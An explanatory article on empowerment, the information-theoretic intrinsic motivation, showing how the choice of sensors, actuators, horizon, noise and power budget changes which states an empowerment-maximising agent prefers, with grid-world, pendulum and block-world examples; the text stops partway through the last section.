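# How the choice of sensors and actuators determines what an empowerment objective rewards

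## What empowerment measures and what must be fixed before it can be computed

Empowerment is a quantity from information theory that measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions could affect what its sensors later register. An agent is anything that senses and acts, such as an animal, a robot or a program in a simulated world. An agent whose actions change nothing it can perceive has zero bits, and an agent that can reliably bring about either of two distinguishable outcomes has one bit. Researchers mostly use empowerment as an intrinsic motivation, which is a drive computed from the agent's own sensing and acting rather than from a task reward.

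Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the objective in *Empowerment* (2005). They objected that engineers have to design a new utility function for each system and task, while living things seem to manage with something more general. They thought that more sugar gives a bacterium more options, as higher rank does for a chimpanzee and more money does for a person. They summarized the idea as "everything else being equal, keep your options open," and took a precedent from the board game Othello, where having more available moves is, on average, a sign of a better position.

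Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv called empowerment universal because it applies to any set of sensors and actuators and nobody has to say which states are good. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a long review of the early work, also calls it task-independent, "apart from minor niche-dependent parameters". An AI built on this principle alone would seek only control, but somebody has to supply the set of actions and the set of outcomes that the formula needs. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) explains that "universal" means the definition is the same in every scenario. The states it favours can still differ depending on the actions and outcomes supplied.

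### The loop and the formula

The definition uses a model called the perception-action loop. The model has three variables at each time step *t*: the sensor reading S, the action A, and R, which stands for everything else, including the environment and the agent's body. The state of R produces the sensor reading, and the agent chooses an action based on that reading. R and the action together produce the next state of R, perhaps with some randomness.

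To measure what the agent could do rather than what it does, Klyubin and colleagues cut the loop's link from sensor to action. The agent may now choose any sequence of *n* actions, where *n* is the horizon. Their 2008 paper compares this to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" left behind. The loop is then a communication channel in the engineer's sense, in which the actuators send a signal, the environment carries it, and the sensors receive it *n* steps later.

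Write A for the whole sequence of actions and S for the reading at the end. Three lines then give the definition:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

E = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

The first line is entropy, the uncertainty about the reading before it arrives. H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once you know the agent's actions. The difference between them, the mutual information, is how much the reading reveals about the actions. It depends on how often the agent picks each action, so the last line takes the maximum over all possible action probabilities. This maximum, called the channel capacity, is the agent's empowerment.

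Empowerment depends on both H(S) and H(S | A). A screen of static has a huge variety of readings, but knowing what the agent did doesn't reduce uncertainty about them, so H(S) and H(S | A) are equal and the agent has no empowerment over the screen. Correlation between actions and readings is not enough either. Salge and colleagues require that the probabilities come from intervening on the actions, which rules out a hidden common cause that moves actuator and sensor together.

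In a deterministic world the formula collapses into counting. Each action sequence has exactly one result, so H(S | A) is zero and only H(S) remains. Entropy is highest when all the reachable readings are equally likely, and its value is then

E = log₂ (number of distinguishable readings the agent can reach).

The 2005 companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv), gives the simplest case. An agent on an infinite grid can step in four directions or stay put, and it senses its own position. In one step it can reach five cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. In two steps it has 25 action sequences but can reach only 13 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 13, or about 3.70 bits. Empowerment here depends on how many different outcomes the agent can bring about and perceive, not on how many actions it has. An agent with a hundred actions that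 all lead to the same perceived result has, in the paper's words, "no control over the world whatsoever".

### One page, two hands

An example in the founding paper shows how much empowerment depends on which results count as distinguishable. A reader can turn the page of a book with the left hand or the right. If the only result counted is which page lies open afterwards, both actions have the same result, and a reader with just these two actions has zero bits of empowerment. If what the reader sees and feels while turning the page also counts, the two actions have different results and the same reader has one bit, even though the book, the hands and the movements are unchanged.

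Klyubin and colleagues followed this with a harder case, in which a neurosurgeon notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire at will, but the patient never perceives any effect of the firing, directly or indirectly. They concluded that the patient does not control the neuron, because they define what an agent does as what it perceives itself doing, and the view of an all-knowing observer is irrelevant. This definition rules out the neuron but doesn't settle the case of the page, since the reader perceives both the page and the hand. Restricting the measure to what the agent perceives narrows the choice of what to measure but still leaves many options. In the same paper, Klyubin and colleagues let S stand for "some or all" of the agent's sensors. They also allow any function of what happens downstream of the actions to replace the final reading, such as the whole series of readings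 or the contents of the agent's memory.

### Six things to settle

Nobody can compute a value until they have settled:

- the actuator variables, which count as the agent's actions;
- the sensor variables, which count as outcomes;
- the horizon, the number of steps between the first action and the reading that is scored;
- the context, or what the agent knows about the state it starts from;
- the resolution, or how finely the sensor variables tell outcomes apart;
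- for continuous actions, a power budget that limits their size.

Recent papers are more explicit than the early ones that empowerment depends on choices made before it is computed. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines empowerment only relative to a given start state, horizon and output function. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) want to rate machines by bits of control per joule, and they describe their numbers as "benchmark-relative rather than universal". They provide a checklist of conventions to report with every figure, including the horizon, the noise model and the rule for counting energy.

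Computing empowerment also requires choosing between open-loop and closed-loop actions. The original definition is open-loop: the agent chooses a sequence of actions in advance and carries it out without responding to new observations. In a closed-loop version, later actions can depend on what the agent observes along the way, so the input to the channel is a policy rather than a fixed sequence. Salge and colleagues guessed that the difference would be small in most scenarios, though they also cite an example in which feedback raised empowerment. Newer work tends to use the closed-loop version. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) studies the channel capacity from a set of such policies to outcomes. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) does the same, because the humans it models observe the world while they act.

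A horizon that is too short can hide the agent's control. In a toy environment from *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026), the agent makes two choices in a row, each 0 or 1. The environment always returns 0 after the first choice. After the second, it returns 1 if the choices differed and 0 if they matched. Scored one step at a time, the agent appears to control nothing, but scored over two steps it has one bit of empowerment, carried by the two choices jointly. A horizon can also be too long. In a small maze with enough moves, the agent can reach every cell from every other, so all positions score the same and the objective gives it no reason to prefer one. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby, 2017) calls the horizon "the essential free parameter". In the linear system simulated there, only the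 recent part of the control signal affected the final output, so lengthening the horizon beyond a certain window added almost nothing. The dynamics of such a system can therefore suggest a horizon, but nothing comparable suggests which sensors to use.

### Sensors that inform and sensors that score

The calculation uses sensors for two separate purposes, to identify the agent's starting situation and to register the outcome on which its actions are scored. A robot might use a camera to find out which room it is in, while the only outcome counted in its empowerment is the final position of its gripper. In the 2008 formalism of Klyubin and colleagues, the starting situation is described by a context, which consists of variables that the actions being scored cannot affect, such as past readings and past actions. The outcome variables all lie downstream of the actions being scored.

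Better context never lowers empowerment on average, because an agent that knows its situation can always ignore that knowledge and act as an ignorant agent would. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, a primer on this family of measures, points out that context is also necessary for the measure to guide behaviour, because an agent that cannot tell situations apart has the same score for all of them and no reason to prefer any.

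Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, simulated an agent in a small maze with three actions: go left, go right, or visit a cue. Cheese is placed at random on one side and an electric shock on the other, and an arrow at the cue points to the cheese. Once the agent goes left or right, it sees the same thing forever, so its empowerment is zero. At the start, left and right each lead to cheese or shock with even odds, so the agent's choice between them can't be inferred from the resulting observation. They therefore count as one option and the cue as another, which gives an empowerment of log₂ 2, or one bit. After a visit to the cue, each of the three actions has a different, certain result, and empowerment rises to log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. This gain comes entirely from context, because the actions and the scored observations are the same before and after the visit.

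Scoring a wider set of observations can remove the agent's reason to visit the cue. The standard version of this maze, in the software library pymdp, records the agent's position, its reward and the cue as separate channels, which makes 24 possible combined observations. Position alone reveals which action the agent took, so empowerment is at its maximum from the first step and visiting the cue cannot raise it. Wilson and colleagues built their simplified maze to avoid this, and advise anyone using the standard one to compute empowerment over "the relevant modalities". They also suggest counting only the observations about which the agent has preferences. That rule is workable for an agent that has such preferences, but it doesn't help choose the observations for an agent whose only drive is empowerment.

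Other papers make the selection a formal part of the set-up. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that an agent "need not care about its entire future state", and scores actions on a sensed part of it. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proves that, for deterministic systems, empowerment over observations cannot exceed empowerment over the underlying state. The two are equal only if the sensors give a different reading for every final state that a capacity-achieving choice of actions would reach. Scoring on the full state is usually possible only in a simulator, and Takahashi and Hayashi ask anyone who does it to say so.

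### Resolution, noise and power

Counting distinguishable outcomes works when outcomes are discrete, but the bare definition breaks down for continuous quantities such as positions, angles and forces. Suppose an actuator can take any real value between 0 and 1 and the sensor reports that value exactly. A real number has endless digits, so the agent could encode a message of any length in a single action and read it back without error. In the formula, H(S | A) falls to minus infinity and the capacity is infinite. The finite precision of a computer simulation makes the result finite but doesn't solve the problem. Nearly every action still has its own slightly different result, so empowerment comes out as the logarithm of the number of actions tried, a figure Salge and colleagues call meaningless.

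One remedy is to sort readings into bins, but the same review shows that this can introduce false structure. Suppose an agent moves along a line in steps of 0.2, with positions rounded to the nearest whole number. From 1.0 it can move to 0.8 or 1.2, both of which round to 1, so it has one outcome and zero bits. From 1.5 it can move to 1.3, which rounds to 1, or to 1.7, which rounds to 2, so it has two outcomes and one bit. An agent maximising this quantity would seek out the half-way points, although the line is the same everywhere. The calculation alone can't show whether this is an error. If the agent's real sensor reports only whole numbers, the agent does have more perceivable control at 1.5, but if the programmer rounded for convenience, the preference is an artefact. Finer bins may not solve the problem, because with too little data per bin every action seems to have a unique result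 and every state again gets the same maximum score.

The other remedy is to assume some noise in the sensor and a limit on the size of actions. For a single action whose value reaches the sensor with Gaussian noise added, there is a closed formula:

E = ½ log₂ (1 + P/N)

P is the power budget, the largest mean square the action may have, and N is the variance of the noise. A P/N ratio of 3 gives one bit of empowerment, and a ratio of 15 gives two. Empowerment goes to infinity as the noise goes to zero or the budget goes to infinity, so the budget must be finite and the noise must be nonzero. Belikov notes that a learning agent free to choose the range of its actions would raise its score just by making them larger.

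P and N sometimes come from physics, since real sensors are noisy and real motors have limits, but in much of the simulated work the modeller chooses them. Salge and colleagues say in a footnote that they limit the mean square only because it makes the problem tractable, and that other limits would probably suit a real robot better. With several sensors, the assumed noise also determines how much each one counts in the objective. Halving the noise variance on one sensor can add up to half a bit to what the agent gains by controlling it.

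An agent choosing where to go needs only the ranking of states by empowerment, not the exact number of bits. *C-STEP* (2026), a study of safe navigation for mobile agents, argues that adding the same small noise in every state lowers all the scores equally, so the best states stay the same. The derivation assumes that the noise doesn't affect the spread of outcomes, which is roughly true only when the noise is small compared with that spread. Noise that varies from place to place, or is large enough to blur neighbouring outcomes together, can change the ranking. For continuous empowerment, the ranking of states is therefore somewhat more reliable than the exact number of bits.

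### The value of a state and the behaviour that seeks it

Empowerment is a property of a state, given the dynamics and the available actions, not a description of what the agent will do there. The formula takes a maximum over all probability distributions over actions, and the distribution that attains it, typically a well-spread one, is used only to score the state. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, stress that an agent driven by empowerment computes the empowerment of each state within reach and heads for the state with the highest value, rather than acting out that distribution.

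*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes potential empowerment, the capacity available at a state, from effective empowerment, the information that a particular set of learned behaviours actually transmits. Ji and colleagues trained one kind of agent for each on a slope that is easier to descend than to climb. The agent rewarded for potential empowerment climbs to the top, where every route down is open to it. The agent trained for effective empowerment learns and performs a range of different descents. Ji and colleagues remark that modern papers do not always distinguish the two, so a claim that a system "maximises empowerment" can mean either.

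An agent's preferences also create a gap between what it could do and what it does. Wilson and colleagues borrow an example from their co-author Polani. A footballer can send the ball to many places, but one who wants to score and is facing an open goal will send it to only one. The capacity has not changed, but what they call actual empowerment has shrunk. Their cheese-loving agent likewise always has an actual empowerment of zero, because its choices are completely predictable.

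### What an agent can do and what it believes it can do

All of this assumes the probabilities linking actions to readings are correct. Wilson and colleagues call the result objective empowerment when the probabilities are those of the real environment, and subjective empowerment when they are the agent's own beliefs. The two are equal in their maze because they gave the agent true beliefs about how it works. Outside small simulations, the true probabilities are seldom available, and a working agent has only the subjective value to act on.

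In the 2008 paper by Klyubin and colleagues, "objective" instead meant computed with full access to the state of the world, and "subjective" meant computed from the agent's sensory history. An agent computing subjective empowerment in the 2008 sense may be right about how likely each result is but lack information about the current state of the world. In the 2026 sense, it can also be wrong about how likely the results are. A robot that believes a disconnected lever still works will count the lever's supposed effects among its options, rate the spot beside the lever highly, and move there.

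## A grid world with a box: the same actions scored by different sensors

The 2005 companion paper that introduced the agent on an infinite grid also demonstrates how much the choice of sensor variables matters. Klyubin and colleagues added a box that fills one cell, kept the agent's five actions and set the horizon at five steps. The box was either fixed, so an agent walking into it stayed where it was, or pushable, so the agent moved into the box's cell and the box slid one cell further. The sensor reported either the agent's position alone or the positions of both agent and box. For each of the four combinations, they computed empowerment at every starting cell around the box and mapped the results.

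### Four maps

The baseline is the grid with no box. In five steps the agent can reach every cell that is at most five steps away, since it can use up any spare steps by staying put. There is one cell at distance zero, four at distance one, eight at distance two and, in general, 4*k* cells at distance *k*. For a horizon of *n* steps the total is

1 + 4(1 + 2 + … + *n*) = 2*n*² + 2*n* + 1.

With *n* = 5 this gives 61 cells, so the agent's 3,125 possible action sequences have only 61 distinguishable results. Its empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits, wherever it stands.

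With the box in place, Klyubin and colleagues found these ranges:

| What the sensor reports | Fixed box | Pushable box |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's position only | 5.86 to 5.93 bits, lower near the box | 5.93 bits everywhere |
| Positions of agent and box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits, lower near the box | 5.93 to 7.79 bits, higher near the box |

A fixed box lowers empowerment by blocking the agent's movement. An agent right beside the box can't enter its cell and needs two extra steps to reach the cells directly behind it. This puts two of those cells out of range, so the agent has 58 possible outcomes instead of 61, and its empowerment is log₂ 58, or about 5.86 bits. Adding the box's position to the sensor doesn't change this value, because the position is the same whatever the agent does.

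A pushable box never blocks the agent, so an agent that senses only its own position still has 61 possible readings from every cell, and its empowerment is the same everywhere. If the sensor also reports the box's position, it can distinguish some outcomes that previously looked the same. Suppose the agent starts beside the box. It can stay put for five steps, or it can push the box once, step back and wait. It ends in the same cell either way, but pushing leaves the box one cell further away. Empowerment now counts joint positions of agent and box, and near the box there are many more of these than there are cells the agent can reach.

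Counting the outcomes for an agent in the same row as the box shows how quickly the effect grows:

| Steps from the box | Fixed box, either sensor | Pushable box, agent sensed | Pushable box, both sensed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 61 (5.93 bits) | 61 (5.93 bits) | 61 (5.93 bits) |
| 5 | 60 (5.91) | 61 (5.93) | 61 (5.93) |
| 4 | 59 (5.88) | 61 (5.93) | 64 (6.00) |
| 3 | 58 (5.86) | 61 (5.93) | 76 (6.25) |
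| 2 | 58 (5.86) | 61 (5.93) | 108 (6.75) |
| 1 | 58 (5.86) | 61 (5.93) | 179 (7.48) |

The published maximum of 7.79 bits, which is log₂ 221, is for an agent that starts on top of the box. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv repeated the experiment with the sensed, pushable box in *On Preferred States of Agents* (2008) and pointed out that the agent can start on top of the box but can never return there. From the top, it can step off in any direction and push the box from any side. An agent that has to walk to the box has an empowerment of at most 7.48 bits.

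### What an empowerment-seeker would do

Klyubin and colleagues computed maps but did not run an agent on them, so we must assume a rule for acting to infer how an agent would behave. The simplest is the one-step greedy rule used in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015). Under this rule, the agent takes the action that leads to the state with the highest expected empowerment.

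When the box can be pushed and the agent can sense it, a greedy agent within range walks up to the box. If it then pushes the box straight ahead, it is still beside the box and its empowerment is still 7.48 bits, so pushing and standing still are equally good. The agent gains from being able to move the box but has no reason to move it anywhere in particular.

If the agent doesn't sense the box, every action leads to the same score, so it has no preference among them. It might push the box, but only by accident.

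The agent only weakly avoids a fixed box. In the box's row or column, the agent can lose up to three outcomes, while elsewhere within five steps it loses only one, the box's own cell. A greedy agent beside the box would therefore step out of that row or column, but would usually have no reason to go further, because the neighbouring cells score no better until the box is near the edge of the agent's five-step range. The penalty is at most 0.07 bits, whereas walking up to a sensed, pushable box gains 1.55 bits.

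Anthony and colleagues computed empowerment for horizons of three, five and seven steps, and found it constant wherever the agent was too far away to affect the box within that many steps. Empowerment therefore gives an agent ten cells away no reason to approach the box, even if the agent can sense it. The researchers suggested that an agent in an unknown world should start with a short horizon and lengthen it until some states score better than others, or explore at random.

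### The same physical outcomes, grouped differently

The two conditions with a pushable box have identical physics, so an agent beside the box can bring about the same 179 arrangements of agent and box in both. A sensor that reports both positions gives 179 different readings for these arrangements, and a sensor that reports only the agent's position gives 61. As Salge and colleagues point out in their review, the better sensor only lets the agent tell apart states that "were present all along", without letting it produce new ones. This is an example of the limit on empowerment over observations proved in *Prediction and Empowerment*.

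None of the four maps shows a change of sensor alone reversing the agent's preference, although such cases can be constructed. When Klyubin and colleagues removed the box from the sensor, the agent's attraction to the box became indifference. Attraction turned into avoidance only when they changed the physics by fixing the box in place.

The two maps for the fixed box also show that some changes of sensor make no difference. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) proves more generally that, for agents that learn a set of skills (policies with distinguishable outcomes), maximising empowerment has solutions that ignore features of the state irrelevant to control. In one example, the agent is at the same place in a maze in two states, but the walls are different colours. The same actions have the same effects in both states, so the agent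 can represent them identically. The proof assumes that the agent observes the full state and that its learned representation keeps only what helps to identify the skill. Under these conditions, adding sensors for things the agent cannot affect need not change what it prefers, so the important choices are about sensors for things it can affect, like the pushable box.

### Whether anyone has to tell the agent about the box

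In the two maps where the sensor reports both positions, the actions, sensor and calculation were the same and only the physics differed. Yet the agent was more empowered near a pushable box and less empowered near a fixed one. Klyubin and colleagues concluded from this that the presence of the box "need not be 'encoded' into empowerment at all", and that empowerment picks out places that people would also find interesting.

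A fixed box lowers empowerment nearby even when the sensor reports only the agent's position. Klyubin and colleagues add that an agent with no sensor for the box could infer that something had changed, because its moves would no longer have their usual results. A pushable box affects empowerment only if the sensor includes the box's position. Nobody has to specify that the box is movable or worth approaching, but without its position in the sensor, the agent cannot detect the box even indirectly, and the area around it no longer stands out on the empowerment map.

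Anthony and colleagues offered some independent support for the idea that empowerment identifies important places. They built a graph of 419,121 states of the box world, linked by actions, and computed each state's closeness centrality, which is high when the paths from that state to all the others are short. Within the agent's horizon, central states also had high empowerment. However, each state in their graph was a joint position of agent and box. A graph of the agent's positions alone would be a uniform grid, in which the cells near the box wouldn't stand out. The correlation therefore shows that empowerment tracks the structure of the chosen state space, but not that the state space should include the box.

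Mohamed and Rezende trained neural networks to estimate five-step empowerment from images of a room that was empty or contained a fixed box, a movable box or a row of four movable boxes. As in the earlier maps, empowerment was low around the fixed box and high around the movable ones. They argued that an agent working from pixels doesn't need a hand-designed description of the state, because it reasons about everything it can see. Using pixels does spare the designer from listing objects one by one, but scoring everything in view is still a choice of sensor variables. It rules out the flat map, for instance, because any visible box that the agent can push affects its score.

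Anthony and colleagues suggest that evolution has already selected the sensors and actuators a successful animal needs, and that these are a guide to which states it should visit. An artificial agent has no such history, so its designer has to choose them.

### Choosing sensors as a way to steer

Salge and colleagues conclude from the same four maps that a designer could change an agent's behaviour by computing empowerment for only some of its sensor input, since the most empowered state can depend on the sensor as well as on the world. For example, they suggest selecting a location sensor for an agent that should concentrate on changing its location. In the formula of *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, a designer could do this by changing a single matrix.

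The choice of sensor therefore partly specifies the agent's goal, as a reward function would, but much less precisely. A reward function can specify that the box should end up in a particular corner, while a sensor for the box's position specifies only that the agent should be able to put the box in many different places.

*Scaling Empowered Agents* tests this kind of steering on a trained agent, a simulated ant in a walled arena with a ball it can kick. In one version, the researchers defined empowerment over all 42 variables of the simulation, including the ant's joint angles, its position and the ball's position. In the other, they used only the ball's position. The ant could observe everything in both versions, so only the scored outcomes differed. When scored on all 42 variables, the ant walked to the middle of the arena, away from the walls, and stayed there. When scored on the ball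 alone, it walked to the ball. The researchers restricted the variables because an agent can otherwise gain empowerment by disturbing things under its control that don't matter.

In the grid world, the equivalent of the ball-only sensor would report only the box's position. An agent too far away to push the box would then have zero bits, while an agent beside it could put the box in 19 different places, for 4.25 bits. The agent would therefore approach the box, just as it does when the sensor reports both positions. The ant's 42 variables also included the ball's position, yet the ant went to the middle of the arena instead of the ball. On the grid, every joint position counts as a separate outcome, so adding the box to the sensor can only add outcomes. In the arena, a learned model estimates which outcomes are distinguishable, and the ball is a small part of those outcomes.

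The estimation method also seems to matter. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) estimated empowerment over future states in the same kind of ant-and-ball arena, using recorded movements instead of new trials. The estimate was highest right beside the ball, both when the ball was off-centre and when it was in a corner. It rose as the ant approached, dropped sharply when the ant kicked the ball away, and rose again as the ant walked back to it. The results may disagree because the two learned models weigh the variables differently, which would be a difference in resolution. Another possible reason is that Garg and colleagues trained their estimator to stay close to the recorded behaviour, which already included walking up to the ball and dribbling it.

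The agent loses no options when it pushes a box on the grid, because the box moves one cell and stays within reach. But when the ant kicks the ball, the ball rolls away and the ant loses the options it provided. An ant that maximised this estimate would therefore have a reason to stand beside the ball without kicking it.

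## A pendulum and a block world: the same objective with different actuators

The grid-world maps compared different sensors for an agent with the same five actions. Two later sets of experiments changed what the agent could do and kept the scored outcomes fixed. *Approximation of Empowerment in the Continuous Domain* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2012) varied the strength of a motor driving a pendulum. In their 2014 paper on changing the environment, Salge and colleagues put agents with three different bodies into the same small block world.

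### A weak motor and an upright pendulum

The pendulum is a pole on a pivot, and a motor can push it in either direction. Each action is a sequence of four pushes, each lasting one time step, and the outcome is the pendulum's angle and speed at the end. Salge and colleagues assumed noise with a variance of one in both readings. They also limited the total power of the four pushes, and that limit also determines how hard the simulated motor can push.

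The pendulum starts at rest, hanging straight down, and the agent follows the greedy rule. Every hundredth of a simulated second, it calculates where pushes of several different strengths would take the pendulum if each lasted half a second, then applies the best one until the next choice.

With a small budget, the motor is too weak to lift the pendulum straight to the top. The agent instead pushes at full strength one way until the pendulum stops rising, then the other way, and each swing goes higher. Near the top, the agent brakes, and the pendulum comes to rest upright.

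A weak agent has more control over an upright pendulum than a hanging one, so empowerment favors the upright position even though the objective doesn't specify it. When the pendulum hangs down, gravity undoes most of the effect of a small push. When it stands upright, gravity amplifies the push, so the agent can choose among more futures. Tiomkin and colleagues gave this example in their 2017 paper on control capacity and noted that empowerment often leads agents to unstable balance points and keeps them there.

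The agent follows small differences in empowerment, which ranges only from 0.20 to 0.33 bits on the map for the published run. Empowerment also doesn't rise steadily along the way, because momentum carries the pendulum through states with lower empowerment than the ones it has left. Salge and colleagues suggest in a later review that this helps the agent, since momentum carries it past local peaks where a greedy agent in a maze would get stuck.

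Other studies of weak motors got the same result with different conventions. Jung, Polani and Stone, in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012), gave the agent a short list of fixed forces instead of a continuous range, and the pendulum still swung up and balanced. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023), limited the motor to a torque of one newton-metre and used a horizon of half a second. Their pendulum reached the top after about 13 seconds, and tiny torques then kept it there. With two variants of the objective, which counted different parts of the action sequence and of the resulting motion, it took about 10 seconds. The method also balanced a pole on a moving cart and a double pendulum with a motor only at its middle joint, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* extends it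 to a linked pair of pendulums.

The upright result therefore holds for several choices of which actions and readings count. But Tiomkin and colleagues deliberately studied only weak agents, because an agent with unlimited force can reach any state, which they considered too easy to be interesting. Their results don't show what an empowerment-seeker does with a strong motor.

### Why a stronger motor can leave it hanging

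Salge and colleagues repeated their experiment with power budgets and time steps from 0.1 to 1.5. In some runs the pendulum came to rest upright, in some it swung up but kept oscillating, and in others it never left the bottom. The pendulum reached the top under every power budget with at least one time step, so the motor was always strong enough. When the pendulum stayed down, it was because of the empowerment map the agent was following.

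In the maps for a time step of 0.7, the hanging position has low empowerment at low power, and the agent moves away from it. As the power budget grows, a ridge of high empowerment appears around that position. A greedy agent that starts on the ridge stays there because no nearby state has higher empowerment.

To see why the ridge appears, it helps to split the pendulum into separate channels. Each push changes both the angle and the speed, so the two readings don't give the agent two independent ways of affecting the outcome. A standard technique from linear algebra, singular value decomposition, finds two combinations of pushes whose effects on the final angle and speed don't interfere with each other. These act as two parallel Gaussian channels. Each has a gain, which measures how strongly the pendulum amplifies that combination of pushes. With noise of variance one, total empowerment is

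E = max [½ log₂(1 + g₁P₁) + ½ log₂(1 + g₂P₂)], with P₁ + P₂ = P.

Here g₁ and g₂ are the gains, P₁ and P₂ are the power given to each channel, and P is the total power available. Because of the logarithm, each extra unit of power in a channel adds less than the one before.

The best division follows a rule called water-filling. Power goes first to the channel with the higher gain, until another unit there would add no more than it would in the weaker channel. The two channels then share the rest. If the budget runs out before that point, the weaker channel gets no power and contributes nothing to empowerment.

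An invented example shows how this can reverse a preference. State X has one channel with a gain of 4. State Y has two channels, each with a gain of 2, and since they are equal the agent splits its power evenly between them. The scores are then

E(X) = ½ log₂(1 + 4P)

E(Y) = 2 × ½ log₂(1 + 2 × P/2) = log₂(1 + P).

| Total power | State X: one channel, gain 4 | State Y: two channels, gain 2 each |
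|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 bits | 0.58 bits |
| 1 | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| 10 | 2.68 | 3.46 |

With the gains fixed, an empowerment-seeker's preference between X and Y depends on its total power. It prefers X when total power is below 2, because a weak agent gets the most empowerment from a single channel that amplifies strongly. Above 2 it prefers Y, because a second channel then adds more than stronger amplification does.

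The upright pendulum resembles X and the hanging one resembles Y. Near the top, gravity amplifies early pushes, and the angle and speed grow together, so one channel is strong and the other is very weak. Near the bottom, the pendulum has already begun to swing back from an early push by the time a late one arrives. Early and late pushes therefore produce different combinations of angle and speed, and the two channels are closer in strength.

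We can do a rough calculation with the four-step equations that Salge and colleagues derived, using a time step of 0.7 seconds and setting gravity divided by the pendulum's length to 1 in the same units. The two channels then have gains of about 8.9 and 0.24 at the top, and about 2.8 and 1.2 at the bottom. The second channel is worth using only when the budget exceeds about 4 at the top, or about 0.5 at the bottom. With a budget of 0.5, hanging straight down has slightly lower empowerment than hanging half a radian to one side. With a budget of 5, it has slightly higher empowerment, so the hanging position is a local peak.

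In this calculation, the top still scores higher than the bottom until the budget reaches about 13. In the maps that Salge and colleagues published, the upright position has high empowerment at every budget shown, up to 5. A strong agent that stays down may therefore be stuck at a local peak of empowerment, and one that planned further ahead might still swing up. Extra power reverses the ranking of some states, but not necessarily that of top and bottom.

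### Whether the reversal is real

Salge and colleagues noticed that the ridge appears at roughly the power at which the motor can lift the pendulum directly, without first building up swings. They suspected that the map reflected a real change in what the agent could do. In a later review, they suggest that an agent with weak actuators has to manoeuvre carefully into a good position, while one with strong actuators can stay at the bottom because it can reach everywhere it needs to from there.

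The same review gives a reason to doubt the reversal. Water-filling depends on the mean-square limit, but a robot arm is more likely to have hard limits, such as accelerations between −4 and +10 metres per second squared. Salge and colleagues knew of no direct way to calculate capacity under hard limits with several actuators and correlated noise, so they could not check whether the reversal would still occur. Their approximation also treats the effect of each push as linear, which is less accurate for the larger pushes where the reversal appears.

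Changing the time step alters only the empowerment calculation, whereas changing the power budget also alters the motor. The time step sets how far ahead the agent computes its empowerment, which can determine whether the same pendulum balances, spins or hangs partway up. With very short steps, in the worst case, the agent pushes the pendulum upwards until gravity balances the motor and holds it there, because it doesn't compute far enough ahead to find that swinging back first would take it higher. In other runs it reaches the top too fast to stop and spins right round. With very long steps, the linear approximation breaks down and spurious patterns appear on the map.

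The choice of sensor also changes the pendulum's map. When Salge and colleagues scored a single step using 36 bins for angle and none for speed, the map became a simple wave that depended almost entirely on the angle. Adding two bins for speed, one for each direction, produced more structure, and using 20 brought the map close to the one they had calculated without bins. They compared only the maps and did not test how a pendulum scored on angle alone would behave.

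### Three bodies in one block world

The 2014 experiments replaced the pendulum with a simple three-dimensional world inspired by the game Minecraft. It measures 3 × 3 × 8 blocks. Earth fills the lowest five levels, and the agent starts just above the ground in the middle. Salge and colleagues compared three bodies:

- The climbing agent can move in four directions, and steps up automatically when a single block is in its way.
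- The non-climbing agent can't step up, so any block in its way stops it.
- The flying agent can also move up and down, and doesn't fall.

All three agents can pick up an adjacent block, carry one block at a time, put it down in an empty space, destroy it or do nothing. Earth blocks stay where the agent puts them, even in mid-air, but the climbing and non-climbing agents fall if nothing is beneath them.

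The horizon is 15 steps. The standard agent has 12 actions, so there are about 15 quadrillion possible sequences, too many to check. Instead, for each action it could take next, the agent simulates 1,000 random sequences from the resulting state and estimates empowerment by counting the different locations where it ends up. It takes the action with the highest count and breaks ties at random.

Sampling also affects what the agent values. If one random sequence in 1,000 leads to a certain location, the agent has about a 63% chance of finding it. If only one in 10,000 does, the chance is under 10%. The agent therefore favours options it can reach in many ways, and may overlook distant ones that require an exact series of moves. Salge and colleagues saw this as an advantage, since an option with several routes is harder to lose.

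After 1,000 turns, the worlds looked very different for the three bodies. The climbing agent usually dug down first, then used the blocks to build something like a staircase to the upper levels. The pit also worked as a staircase, so the agent could move quickly between the top and the bottom. The flying agent dug out the central column and destroyed the blocks, because blocks are only obstacles to an agent that can fly. It often left the corner blocks in place, since removing them would have meant leaving its good position in the middle for a small gain.

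The non-climbing agent mostly stayed where it was and left the ground intact. If it dug down, it couldn't climb back to the surface. Its score still includes the underground places it could dig to within 15 steps, although it never goes to them and would lose most of its other options if it did. Salge and colleagues point to an alternative measure, called sustainable empowerment, that counts only the states from which the agent could return.

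### One body in a world built by another

To test how closely each world fitted its builder, Salge and colleagues ran a typical simulation for each body. At each turn, they calculated how much empowerment an agent with a different body would have if it took the builder's place.

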